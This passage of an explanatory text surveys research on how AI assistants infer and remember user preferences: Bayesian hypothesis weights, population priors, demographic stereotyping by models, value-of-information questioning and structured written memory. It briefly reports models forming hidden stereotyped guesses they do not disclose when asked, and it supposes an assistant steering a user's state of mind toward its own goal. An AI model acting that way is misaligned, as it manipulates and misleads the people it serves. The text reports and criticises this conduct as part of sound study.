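If the choice passes, the language model writes five hypotheses about the user, reusing relevant ones from earlier conversations. On later turns it can revise or replace each hypothesis based on the new choice. For each hypothesis, it then scores every reply as if that hypothesis were true. The noisy-choice rule, with β fixed at 1, converts these scores into the probability of the user's actual choice under each hypothesis. As in the filtering rule, the system multiplies each hypothesis's old weight by that probability and divides each result by their total.

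Suppose Ana asks how to get to the coast and picks a short reply over a long one. The five hypotheses each start with a weight of 0.2. For simplicity, she then makes a second choice with the same scores, and the system does not reword the hypotheses.

| Hypothesis about Ana | Score of short reply minus score of long reply | Probability of her choice | Weight after one choice | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
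| Wants short answers | 2 | 0.881 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Wants a single recommendation | 1 | 0.731 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Wants a friendly tone | 0 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Wants reasons for every suggestion | −1 | 0.269 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Wants prices compared | −2 | 0.119 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

When very few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the system resamples. It draws a new set of five from the old one, and heavier hypotheses are more likely to be drawn, sometimes more than once. It then merges any that mean nearly the same thing and fills the empty places with hypotheses about something different, a step called perturbing. If "wants short answers" appears three times, the system keeps one copy and might add two new hypotheses, one about humour and one about technical language.

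At the end of a conversation, the system consolidates the five weights into a larger long-term memory:

new memory weight = (1 − α) × old memory weight + α × final weight

α = (1 − e⁻ⁿ) × √(1 − H)

In this formula, n is the number of choices the system learned from, and H is the entropy of the weights, scaled so that it is 1 when they are equal and 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight. This α is unrelated to the one in AutoToM. After Ana's two choices, H is 0.74 and α is 0.44. If "wants short answers" had a weight of 0.2 in memory, its weight is now 0.56 × 0.2 + 0.44 × 0.47 = 0.32. If the conversation had left the five weights equal, α would be 0 and the memory weights would not change.

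In this formula, old evidence fades only when new evidence arrives. If Ana goes away for a year, her stored weights don't change, whereas the assistant in the train example would gradually become less sure. Each stored hypothesis also has a topic label, so a preference about recipes need not affect advice about trains. The label becomes broader if the hypothesis keeps explaining choices on other topics.

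Consolidation can also preserve information the system should forget. In one test, the system was supposed to forget that a simulated user read African literary classics. It learned not to assume this, but during the same exchange it also formed hypotheses that the user was interested in postcolonial literature. Those hypotheses remained in the final profile and hinted at what the user had read.

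### How well HyperTrace predicts choices

Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on 50 users from each of two datasets. PRISM contains real people's conversations with language models, and PersonaMem-v2 is a benchmark of simulated users. After 20 turns, HyperTrace predicted with an accuracy of 0.61 which reply a PRISM user would choose. The best of the other methods, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a running summary of up to ten bullet points, reached 0.54. On PersonaMem-v2, HyperTrace reached 0.38 and Dynamic Cheatsheet reached 0.30.

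HyperTrace's performance also dropped less when information was missing. When the researchers withheld 80 per cent of the choices on PRISM, the score of a cheaper version of the system fell from 0.59 to 0.56, while Dynamic Cheatsheet's fell from 0.54 to 0.46. The results for HyperTrace's written user profiles were less clear. The profiles matched PRISM users' own survey answers better than other methods' profiles did, but a rival method scored slightly higher on PersonaMem-v2.

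It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the weights. Removing the step that filters out uninformative exchanges lowered accuracy on PRISM to 0.51, below Dynamic Cheatsheet. Removing the long-term memory lowered it to 0.55, about the same as Dynamic Cheatsheet. The researchers did not test a version that kept both but gave the five hypotheses equal weights. With only 50 users, small differences between versions could also be due to chance.

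The system needs people to choose between replies, which most users rarely do. It does not learn directly from complaints such as "that was far too long", even though one such complaint would be more informative than several choices.

### What the weights mean, and how a set collapses

HyperTrace's weights only rank the five hypotheses by how well each explains Ana's choices. A weight of 0.47 on "wants short answers" does not mean there is a 47 per cent chance that she wants short answers, because the weights are not calibrated. If they were, hypotheses given a weight of 0.47 would turn out to be true about 47 per cent of the time.

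One reason is that the hypotheses don't exclude each other. Ana may want both short answers and a single recommendation, but the weights have to add up to one, so support for either takes weight away from the other. The weights also depend on how the language model uses its scoring scale. If it doubled all the differences in the table, "wants prices compared" would have a weight of 0.007 after one choice instead of 0.05. Shen and colleagues found that repeated scoring by the same model gave very similar results, but they present this as a check on consistency, not as evidence of calibration. An assistant therefore shouldn't use a rule such as "act without asking if the weight is above 0.9" until somebody has compared the weights with what users want.

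Updating can also put nearly all the weight on one of the five hypotheses. The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 5 when all five weights are equal and 1 when a single hypothesis has all the weight. In Ana's case, it falls from 5 to 3.8 after one choice and to 2.8 after two.

Resampling can hide the fact that the hypotheses have collapsed into one. If one hypothesis has nearly all the weight, the new set may consist of five copies of it. The standard procedure then gives each copy a weight of 0.2, so the effective sample size returns to 5 even though the system is considering only one idea. HyperTrace therefore also compares the hypotheses' meanings and treats any two with a similarity of at least 0.8 as duplicates. In a test with 28 users, replacing duplicates with reworded versions of the same idea gave an accuracy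 of 0.56, compared with 0.59 for adding hypotheses about something new.

A collapse just before the end of a conversation can do lasting damage. The consolidation formula treats concentrated weights as a sign of strong evidence, so a collapsed set has more influence over long-term memory than a set whose weights are still spread out.

Neither warning sign appears if the five hypotheses are all different and all wrong. If each gives Ana's choice a probability of 0.1, their weights stay at 0.2 and the effective sample size stays at 5. The system can look for this problem in the total it divides by, which is the probability it gave her choice before seeing it. In the table, this total rises from 0.50 for the first choice to 0.66 for the second because the set is getting better at predicting her. If this total stays low over many choices, the system needs new hypotheses, no matter how evenly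 the weights are spread.

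## Choosing a starting assumption and deciding when to ask

The calculations for Ana's first trip assumed even odds that she wanted speed or to save money, although nothing about Ana justified those odds. An assistant's prior about a new person determines almost everything it does at first. The assistant can wait for the person's behaviour to correct the prior, or it can ask.

### A prior for someone new

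A uniform prior gives every possibility the same probability. Its results depend on how the designer lists the possibilities, so it is less neutral than it looks. If a list of two possibilities is changed by splitting "save money" into "save money out of need" and "save money on principle", the starting probability that Ana is thrifty rises from a half to two thirds, though nobody has learned anything about her.

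A population prior comes from records of other people. Suppose 80 per cent of passengers on Ana's line would rather save money. Booking the slow train for every new passenger is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, compared with 1 for tossing a coin. But the passengers who want speed always get the wrong train, whereas a coin toss would have given half of them the right one.

If Ana is one of those passengers, the assistant also takes longer to find out. After she compares both trains and takes the fast one, it assigns a probability of 0.65 to her valuing speed, whereas it would have assigned 0.88 if it had started from even odds. A second such trip raises the figure to 0.93. If her preferences stay the same, four such trips are enough to raise even a prior of one in a thousand above one half, but no number of trips can raise a prior of zero.

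Population records can also show which preferences go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these correlations in a system called CAPE, which learns them from other users' complete profiles. CAPE then represents a new user with a hidden variable that affects all of that user's preferences, so each answer also changes its predictions about topics it hasn't asked about. In one example, when a user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE infers that the user probably likes formality and asks about formal definitions next. If the user likes a conversational tone, it asks about humour instead.

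The researchers tested CAPE on simulated users who wanted medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions explained in particular ways. Each user cared about only two to four of the many possible features of an explanation, and each system could ask the user five questions. A score of 0 means the final answer suited the user no better than one written without knowing their preferences, and 100 means it suited them as well as one written from their full profile.

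| Method | Medical | Mathematics | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE averaged 80.8 and the trained language model 68.5, although CAPE has about 12,000 parameters and the language model has 8 billion. On the mathematics problems, the language model had learned to ask every user the same questions.

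Assuming the population average, without asking any questions, scored 75.5 overall, so most of CAPE's advantage over a generic answer comes from knowing what people usually want. CAPE's five questions add about five points, which matter most to users who differ from the average, because a population prior serves them worst. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users are less consistent than simulated ones, and that correlations learned from a population can reflect that population's social biases.

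### When a group stands in for a person

An assistant can narrow a population prior by including only people who resemble Ana in age, education or region. The calculation is the same, but the assistant is stereotyping Ana if it treats the group's typical preferences as hers.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven language models the demographic profiles of 1,000 people from the World Values Survey. The models had to predict each person's answers to 55 questions. For five of the seven, the profile improved the average correlation between predicted and real answers. With GPT-5.1, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

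The researchers also counted how often a model's predictions were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's own answers were. With another random member of the group in place of the model, this happened about 50 per cent of the time. With GPT-5.1 it happened 80.8 per cent of the time. It happened more often with larger Llama and Qwen models than with smaller ones.

A high figure on this measure can be reasonable. A forecaster who knew only Ana's age, education and region would do best by guessing near the middle of her group on every question, and would score close to 100 per cent. But the forecaster would be wrong to present those guesses as knowledge of Ana, or to keep them when better evidence arrives.

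When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with simulated conversations about careers or investments, GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32.4 per cent. They see this as a partial cure for stereotyping. But although the model's predictions moved away from the group, they did not get closer to individuals' real answers. Their correlation with those answers also fell, to 0.54 after career conversations and 0.57 after investment ones, slightly below the 0.58 that GPT-5.1 achieved with no information.

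A model can also guess a user's group from what they talk about, but it should rarely rely on one cue. Suppose a group makes up 6 per cent of users, and its members are three times as likely as other people to mention miso soup. One mention raises the probability that the user belongs to the group from 6 to 16 per cent. Six independent cues of that strength would raise it to 98 per cent, but somebody who likes one Japanese dish probably likes several for the same reason, so mentioning six dishes is much weaker evidence.

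Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested how three small language models respond to such cues. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. In each conversation, a simulated user introduces themselves, sometimes stating a group. The user then asks for advice in six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that are either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

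The researchers used probes, small classifiers that extract information from a network's internal activity, to identify which group the model associated with the user. When users had not stated their race, the probe's output for Google's Gemma 2 9B was "Asian" in 7.4 per cent of neutral conversations and 98.8 per cent of those with stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were zero and 24.6 per cent.

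Before each probe reading, the researchers inserted a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is", which invites a guess. The probe results alone therefore don't establish that the model would have used the guess in its advice, though some of the models' answers suggest that it would. Llama, for example, wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture. Yet when the user asked directly, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of answers, so a user who asks a model what it assumes will usually not find out.

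Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. If a user says he is a man, no amount of talk about clothing design should override that. But when users discussed topics stereotypical of another gender, Llama's probe identified the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time. For several groups, Gemma's probe favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected this by steering the model's internal activity towards the group the user had stated. This method failed for users who had not stated a group. Steering the model towards "no information" generally made its answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group more often.

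*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) provides stronger evidence that such guesses affect advice. The researchers compared film recommendations after pairs of conversations that differed only in their demographic cues. Cues associated with Black users or with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white users changed none. The researchers then removed the part of the internal activity that the cue had added. In the three models they tested this way, the removal reduced the cue's influence at least as well as an instruction to ignore demographics did, and the instruction occasionally increased the stereotyping.

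*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that highly explicit demographic cues bias answers more than implicit ones, so a profile field that states a user's gender may do more harm than a hobby that hints at it. Models that take speech as input seem to make little use of the speaker's voice. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that their answers mostly resembled those the underlying text model gave without demographic information.

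An assistant can still use what it knows about a group, provided it also represents how much the group's members differ and lets a person's own words and choices override assumptions based on the group. People may object even to a correct guess, and whether an assistant may keep such guesses is a separate question. When a preference matters to the next decision, asking the person is often simpler.

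### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it for a question as follows:

value of asking = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action after that answer) − (value of the best action now)

The sum runs over every answer the person might give. After Ana's first trip and a chance for her preferences to change, the assistant's belief that she values speed was 0.664. Booking the fast train is worth 0.664 × 2 = 1.33, and booking the slow one is worth 0.67. A truthful answer would let the assistant book the right train for certain, which is worth 2, so asking is worth 2 − 1.33 = 0.67. After her second trip and another chance to change, the belief is 0.849 and asking is worth only 0.30.

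| | After one trip | After two trips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that Ana values speed | 0.664 | 0.849 |
| Value of the best booking now | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| Value of the booking after a truthful answer | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Value of asking | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Value of asking if one answer in ten is wrong | 0.47 | 0.10 |

The assistant should ask only if the answer is worth more to Ana than avoiding the interruption. If avoiding it is worth 0.4 to her, the assistant should ask after the first trip but not after the second. If one answer in ten is wrong and the belief is already above 0.9, asking is worth nothing, because the assistant would book the fast train whatever she said.

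These figures count only the next booking. If the assistant asks after the first trip and learns nothing else before the following booking, the answer is worth another 0.54 at that booking, even with a 0.1 chance that she has changed her mind. A calculation that covers only the next decision therefore undervalues questions about lasting preferences.

The simpler rule of asking whenever confidence falls below some threshold ignores what is at stake. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a correct guess in an animal game is worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10, so at the same level of confidence, a question that settles the diagnosis is worth ten times as much. Their system uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible intention is, and then to simulate the user's answers to a few closed questions. Across the animal game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online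 shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The result is only as accurate as the estimated probabilities. If the assistant put its belief about Ana at 0.95 when the evidence justified 0.664, it would value a question at 0.10 instead of 0.67 and probably not ask.

The assistant can also act first and let Ana correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REVOIR that includes this option. Suppose asking a question takes 0.3 off the value for Ana, and changing a wrong booking takes off 0.5. At a belief of 0.664, asking first is worth 2 − 0.3 = 1.70. Booking the fast train straight away is worth 2 − 0.336 × 0.5 = 1.83, because she has to correct it only about a third of the time. If the ticket cannot be changed, booking straight away is worth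 only 1.33, so the assistant should ask.

On a test of household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about one fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than a version that always asked. General reasoning models were worse at judging when a question would help, and they asked less often as their reasoning effort was increased.

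The burden of an interruption is harder to estimate than the value of a train. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts the questions and adds penalties for those that are hard to read or unlikely to produce a useful answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that depend on the same person's attention. An agent that searches for a missing fact itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks, and an agent that asks can keep working while it waits. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research by Adamczyk and Bailey showing that the timing of an interruption also affects the outcome of a task. A question to Ana about trains is most useful before the assistant buys a ticket it cannot return.

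### Choosing the question

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, an early test of language models as interviewers, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) simply told GPT-4 to ask informative questions, an approach they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). The 388 participants spent five minutes answering the model's questions, labelling examples or writing down their own preferences. GPT-4 then predicted which articles they would want to read, when they thought stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable, or which email addresses they considered valid.

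The model's questions produced better predictions than participants' own written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the researchers also counted how quickly the predictions improved. Yes-or-no questions did better in every subject, though the difference for moral judgements could have been due to chance. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing descriptions. But GPT-4 had no explicit measure of how informative each question would be.

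Optimal experimental design, a statistical method for choosing which observation to make next, measures a question by its expected information gain. This is how uncertain the answer is now, minus how uncertain it would still be if the questioner already knew what it was trying to find out. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which the questioner has to identify a famous man born in the twentieth century. Uncertainty here is entropy in bits, so a yes-or-no answer with even odds has an entropy of 1.

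| Question | Entropy of the answer now | Average entropy if the questioner knew who it was | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal has an unpredictable answer but is almost useless, because even somebody who knew the man's identity could not predict the answer. A method that used only the first column would rate this question nearly as highly as the one about Europe.

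In games of 20 Questions, BED-LLM, which chooses questions by information gain, raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting a model to ask good questions. For GPT-4o guessing animals, the rate rose from 45 to 93 per cent. The system also had to discard guesses that contradicted earlier answers, which GPT-4o often produced. Without that step, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 25 per cent. BED-LLM also improved film recommendations for 200 simulated users after five multiple-choice questions, while choosing the questions with the most unpredictable answers did not.

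Information gain does not depend on what the assistant will do with the answer. Asking whether Ana prefers an aisle seat might remove a full bit of uncertainty, but if neither train takes reservations, the answer doesn't help with this booking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this objection and choose questions by the value of information instead. Information gain works better when an assistant is getting to know someone and can't yet list the decisions the answers will affect.

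### What a request already reveals

People reveal some of their preferences in how they ask for things. If a traveller says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also the most expensive, the choice alone might suggest a taste for expensive flights. The wording suggests that the airline is what matters. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built an observation model that uses both kinds of evidence:

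P(words | preferences) = α × P(words that pick out the best option) + (1 − α) × P(words that describe the preferences)

The constant α is the weight the speaker gives to getting the right flight now rather than helping the listener choose well later. The researchers set it to 0.5. They collected 2,568 requests from pairs of people playing a booking game. One player in each pair had assigned preferences over eight features of a flight, such as price and airline. The model had to infer those preferences and then choose the best of three new flights.

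The system chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time when it used only which flight the person had asked for, 57.8 per cent when it used only how the person's words described their preferences, and 59.1 per cent when it used both. Guessing would score about 33 per cent. The descriptions helped most in the early rounds. Later the choices became more useful, because people kept mentioning the same few features, while each new choice gave some information about every feature.

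The researchers assigned the players their preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how well people describe their own. It does show that an assistant can learn from a request without asking a follow-up question. If Ana says "the quick one, please" instead of "the 8:15", she has partly answered the question about speed.

### Asking people or watching them

Murukannaiah and colleagues distrust surveys about values because Bostyn and colleagues found that people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas do not predict how they act. They propose that an agent learn instead from what its user does, whether the user approves of what the agent does, and whether other people reward or punish it.

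Li and colleagues' experiment gives this view some support. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". In that part of the experiment, predictions based on participants' written rules were slightly worse than predictions made without any information from the participants.

The usual reply is that behaviour misleads too, as Ana's did when she had heard a false rumour or had not seen the slow train. In Lin and colleagues' game, people's descriptions of what they wanted were better evidence than the flights they asked for. Murukannaiah and colleagues' own proposal also relies partly on what people say, since people often approve of an agent's action by saying so.

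The objection is strongest against abstract questions. To answer "Do you value privacy more than safety?", Ana has to summarise hundreds of situations she has not imagined. If she is asked "Shall I book the fast train for tomorrow?", she only has to consider one decision that will affect her. Bostyn and colleagues' finding gives little reason to distrust her answer to the second question, and the participant who was wrong about email addresses in general had no trouble judging a particular one.

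The assistant can treat an answer as an observation that may be wrong, and combine it with what Ana does. Suppose it starts from even odds, she says she would rather save money, and nine in ten such answers are right. She then takes the fast train, having had a 0.3 chance of overlooking the slow one on the departures board. The probability that she values speed is now 0.21, and the probability that she never saw the slow train has risen to 0.69. The most likely explanation for the apparent conflict between her answer and her behaviour is that she didn't know she had a choice, so the assistant should show her both trains before the next trip.

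## Keeping the model as written records

The assistant plans to show Ana both trains for her next trip, but it may have lost that plan by then. A language model starts each conversation with nothing from earlier ones except the text that the surrounding software supplies. An agent built on such a model has to store its beliefs about Ana somewhere, and most current systems store them as text.

### What was said and what it implies

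The simplest memory is the whole history of a person's conversations and actions. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users built from more than a million social-media interactions. Giving a model a user's full history took about 417,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per question, while a written memory took 3,300 to 5,300. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4 per cent with the full history and 49.4 per cent with a written memory, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with a written memory, scoring 51.5 per cent compared with 47.7 per cent with the full history.

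Most memory systems shorten the history by retrieving passages that resemble the current request, extracting short facts, or rewriting everything as a summary. Suppose Ana said in January that she was saving for a deposit and wanted the slow train. In June she mentioned that she had paid the deposit. In July she asks for a ticket to the coast.

| Kind of memory | What the assistant might find in July | What it still has to work out |
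|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passage | "Slow train please, I'm saving for a deposit" | Whether she is still saving |
| Extracted facts | "Prefers the slow train" and "Has paid a deposit" | Whether the second fact affects the first |
| Summary | "Has been careful with money while buying a flat" | What this means for a train ticket |
| Belief about Ana now | "Took the slow train to save for a deposit, which she has now paid" | Which train she would like today |

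The first three entries record what Ana said, and the last records what her words imply about her now and notes missing information that the assistant could ask for.

Summaries also lose detail each time a model rewrites them. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, each update dropped or reworded about 14 per cent of the lines. With room for 4,096 tokens, 83 per cent of the ideas survived to the end. Doubling the space raised this to 91 per cent but improved the answers only slightly.

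*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that stored content leaves too much for the agent to work out. The agent has to judge how strong the evidence for a preference is, where the preference applies, whether it still holds and whether it matters now. Deleting old entries doesn't solve this. Once the entry about the slow train is deleted, the assistant can't tell whether Ana changed her mind or asked it to stop mentioning the subject.

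### The formal picture behind HabitusMem

HabitusMem takes its name from *habitus*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for lasting dispositions that past experience forms and new experience can revise. Its formal model starts from the filtering rule, treating the user's preferences as a hidden state, z, that can change over time. Each statement, choice, correction or request updates the assistant's belief b(z).

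The new part concerns what to write down. Suppose an agent reads a memory m and a request q, then takes action a with probability A(a | q, m). The loss measures how badly that action serves someone whose preferences are z. The best memory is the text that minimises the expected loss:

R(m) = Σ_z b(z) Σₐ A(a | q, m) × loss(a, z; q)

Suppose the assistant is 70 per cent sure that Ana now wants the fast train, and booking the wrong train has a loss of 2. With the memory "prefers the slow train", the agent books the slow train nine times in ten, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.32. With the memory "has finished saving and probably wants speed", it books the fast train nine times in ten, and the expected loss falls to 0.68.

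The request can add evidence to the calculation, as when Ana gives a new delivery address. It also determines which beliefs are useful. When Ana asks for a train ticket, she is no less likely to love gardening, but that belief doesn't help the agent choose a ticket.

Lu and colleagues use a small example to show why a short memory should depend on the request. Suppose there is room for one fact about Ana, and she is equally likely to want an aisle or a window seat and, independently, tea or coffee. A system that gets the request first can always supply the fact it needs. A system that writes the memory in advance has to guess whenever the request concerns the other fact, so it is wrong a quarter of the time, and no other way of filling the same space in advance does better.

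In HabitusMem, the formulas are a rationale for what the records should contain, and the system does not calculate the quantities in them. It computes no numerical posterior, and its training does not measure the agent's losses. Instead, a language model with nine billion parameters, which the paper calls the writer, reads the history and the request and writes the relevant beliefs in words. It learned to do this by imitating example memories. The probabilities it gives to words are not probabilities that its claims are true, so it has no equivalent of HyperTrace's weights to calibrate.

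### Claim, evidence, scope and status

Each record has four fields. These are simplified versions of examples in the paper:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects Penfolds wine | Repeated rejections | Buying wine | Active |
| Wants a certain quantity of oat milk | Instruction given with one order | This delivery only | Active |
| Deliver to the old address | Earlier orders | All deliveries | Superseded by a new address |
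| Likes spicy food | Earlier statement | Choosing restaurants | Retracted |

The evidence field lets the assistant give more weight to a preference the user has stated many times than to one inferred from a single purchase. The scope field limits where a claim applies. The status field marks a claim as active if it still holds, superseded if a later claim has replaced it, and retracted if the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. A retracted claim may still be true, since someone who says "stop suggesting curry" may still like curry.

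In the wine example, a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Other memory systems supply fragments, such as past purchases and a bad review, and the agents using them order the wrong wine or none. HabitusMem records that the user likes mid-priced, layered reds and rejects Penfolds. With those records, the agent places the same order as when it is given a list of the user's true preferences.

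The oat-milk instruction applies to one delivery, where the exact quantity matters, and should have no effect afterwards. When the same user later orders dinner, the writer includes their bland diet and the hospital where they work late shifts. It leaves out the oat milk and their preference for vegetarian food, which applies only when they eat with their partner.

The writer saves only the raw history between requests and writes a new memory whenever the history or the request changes. This prevents a mistake in one memory from carrying over to the next, but it makes every new request slower. On one graphics processor, 5,000 requests took about 24 hours, or 17 seconds each.

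### How well the records work

Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem on two benchmarks. The first, *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), simulates 1,000 people who rarely state their preferences. For instance, someone might ask a chatbot to polish an email that reveals what they like to eat. It has 5,000 questions, each with four reasonable answers, only one of which suits the user. When the benchmark appeared, leading OpenAI models mostly scored between 37 and 48 per cent.

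The second benchmark, *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), requires an agent to act, using 66 software tools to order deliveries, arrange purchases in shops and book travel. It has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appear, change or lapse between tasks. The evidence about each user is scattered through conversations and records of browsing and buying, many of them irrelevant. HabitusMem's evaluation used 771 subtasks and gave the agent four attempts at each.

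These are the results, in per cent, when the agent was Qwen3.5-397B:

| Memory | PersonaMem-v2, correct answers | VitaBench 2.0, average score | VitaBench 2.0, solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Retrieved passages | 46.0 | 28.6 | 8.6 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 47.0 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Rewritten summary | 48.4 | 31.4 | 7.0 |
| Notes (A-MEM) | 48.9 | 29.6 | 10.0 |
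| HabitusMem | 53.7 | 32.9 | 13.1 |
| Full history | 56.9 | 33.8 | 13.0 |
| List of true preferences | not tested | 33.3 | 11.9 |

HabitusMem beat the other short memories in all three columns. Its lead over the full history in the last column was one subtask out of 771. A second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered 48.4 per cent of the PersonaMem-v2 questions correctly with HabitusMem, 4.6 points more than with the next-best short memory. Its average VitaBench score was 35.7 with HabitusMem and 31.2 with the full history.

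The full history was better for multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the agent can tell from the options what to look for. When the Qwen agent had to write its own answers, a grading model scored them 0.326 with HabitusMem, 0.227 with the full history and 0.256 with no memory. HabitusMem's memories had a median length of 515 tokens, about 1/62 of the full history.

HabitusMem has one advantage on PersonaMem-v2 because its writer was trained on that benchmark's training examples. The writer also receives only the first 32,000 characters of each PersonaMem-v2 history, which is less than a quarter of it. Devoting 85 per cent of the writer's input to the most recent messages instead lowered accuracy by three points with Qwen. A real user's change of mind would appear in their latest messages, so a good score under these conditions is weak evidence that the system keeps up with changes.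 On VitaBench 2.0, the writer receives both the earliest and the latest interactions, and it had no training on those tasks.

Chen and colleagues gave several families of models the users' true preferences for the VitaBench tasks, and the best average was still only 52.7 per cent. They also found that agents often chose highly rated or popular items over the ones the user would want. Written memory affected strong and weak models differently. Replacing the full history with a memory the model wrote itself lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model they tried, from 50.3 to 45.4, but raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 14.0 to 23.1.

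### Which parts of HabitusMem matter

Lu and colleagues retrained or altered the writer to find out which parts of the design helped. When they replaced every request with the same question about books on European history, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell from 53.7 to 40.2 per cent, about the same as with no request. The comparison between versions of the writer is less tidy:

| Version of the writer (Qwen agent) | PersonaMem-v2, correct answers | VitaBench 2.0, average score | VitaBench 2.0, solved all four times |
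|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without the request | 38.3 | 25.1 | 8.4 |
| Untrained, with the request | 39.3 | 34.1 | 16.2 |
| Trained only to write beliefs from a history and request | 55.3 | 29.4 | 12.8 |
| Trained on all four tasks, but without the fields | 52.4 | 32.5 | 17.3 |
| HabitusMem | 53.7 | 32.9 | 13.1 |

The four training tasks were writing beliefs from a history, updating them, selecting those relevant to a question, and selecting those needed for an action. Only the first mattered for answering questions, and training on it alone did slightly better than training on all four. The other three helped with tool use, but the researchers did not test them separately on it.

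The evidence, scope and status fields raised accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 by 1.3 points with Qwen and 1.9 with DeepSeek. On VitaBench 2.0 with Qwen, plain sentences without the fields led to more subtasks being solved on all four attempts than the fields did, and so did using an untrained writer that saw the request. With DeepSeek, the fields made no statistically significant difference to tool use. These results support choosing what to write with the request in view much more than they support the four-field format, although a person checking the memory would probably still find the format easier to read.

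### Learning from a screen

HabitusMem learns from conversations and purchases. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from whatever its user does on a computer. It takes screenshots, writes statements about the user and revises them as more evidence arrives. Each statement comes with a confidence score, the observations behind it, an explanation and a number for how quickly it is likely to go out of date.

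When the screen shows a wedding invitation, the system gives "is invited to a friend's wedding" a confidence of 1.0. It gives "needs to buy or rent a suit" 0.4, because nothing on the screen mentions a suit. The system also scores durability. "Is a PhD student" gets 1.0 because it should stay true for a long time, while "is debugging a memory leak" gets 0.6.

A language model writes these scores, so they are closer to estimates than to calculated posteriors. The scores were informative in a study where 18 people judged statements the system had drawn from their email. Participants rated about 76 per cent of the statements accurate, including all of those in the highest confidence category. In a second study, five people used an assistant based on the system for five days, and two asked to keep it.

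Users can edit, add and delete statements. The system also tries to filter out information that the user would not expect it to record. But the user's screen also shows other people's messages, and a friend who sends an invitation has no such controls.

### Keeping a state of mind apart from the memory

A record of facts can miss what a person needs at the moment. Someone who says they have taken a new medicine for two weeks may be worried about side effects, pleased with their progress or thinking of stopping. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for separating a person's current state from the memory of what they have said. Its system, PUMA, has a belief about the person's state, a model of how each reply might change that state, and a separate store of facts. It chooses replies that should reduce its uncertainty or move the person towards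 a goal.

The researchers tested PUMA on counselling conversations in which clients pass through three stages, from not considering a change to preparing for one. PUMA identified the client's current stage 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for a language model with a long prompt. Its advantage was larger in influencing clients; with the same underlying model, it brought 76 per cent of simulated clients to the preparation stage, compared with 52 per cent for the best alternative.

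Those clients were language models following profiles, so the result may not carry over to people. The goal of changing someone's state of mind also needs its own justification. A counselling client has usually agreed to work towards a change, but an assistant that steered Ana's state of mind in the same way would be acting on a goal of its own, even if its beliefs about her were accurate.

### What ChatGPT stores about people

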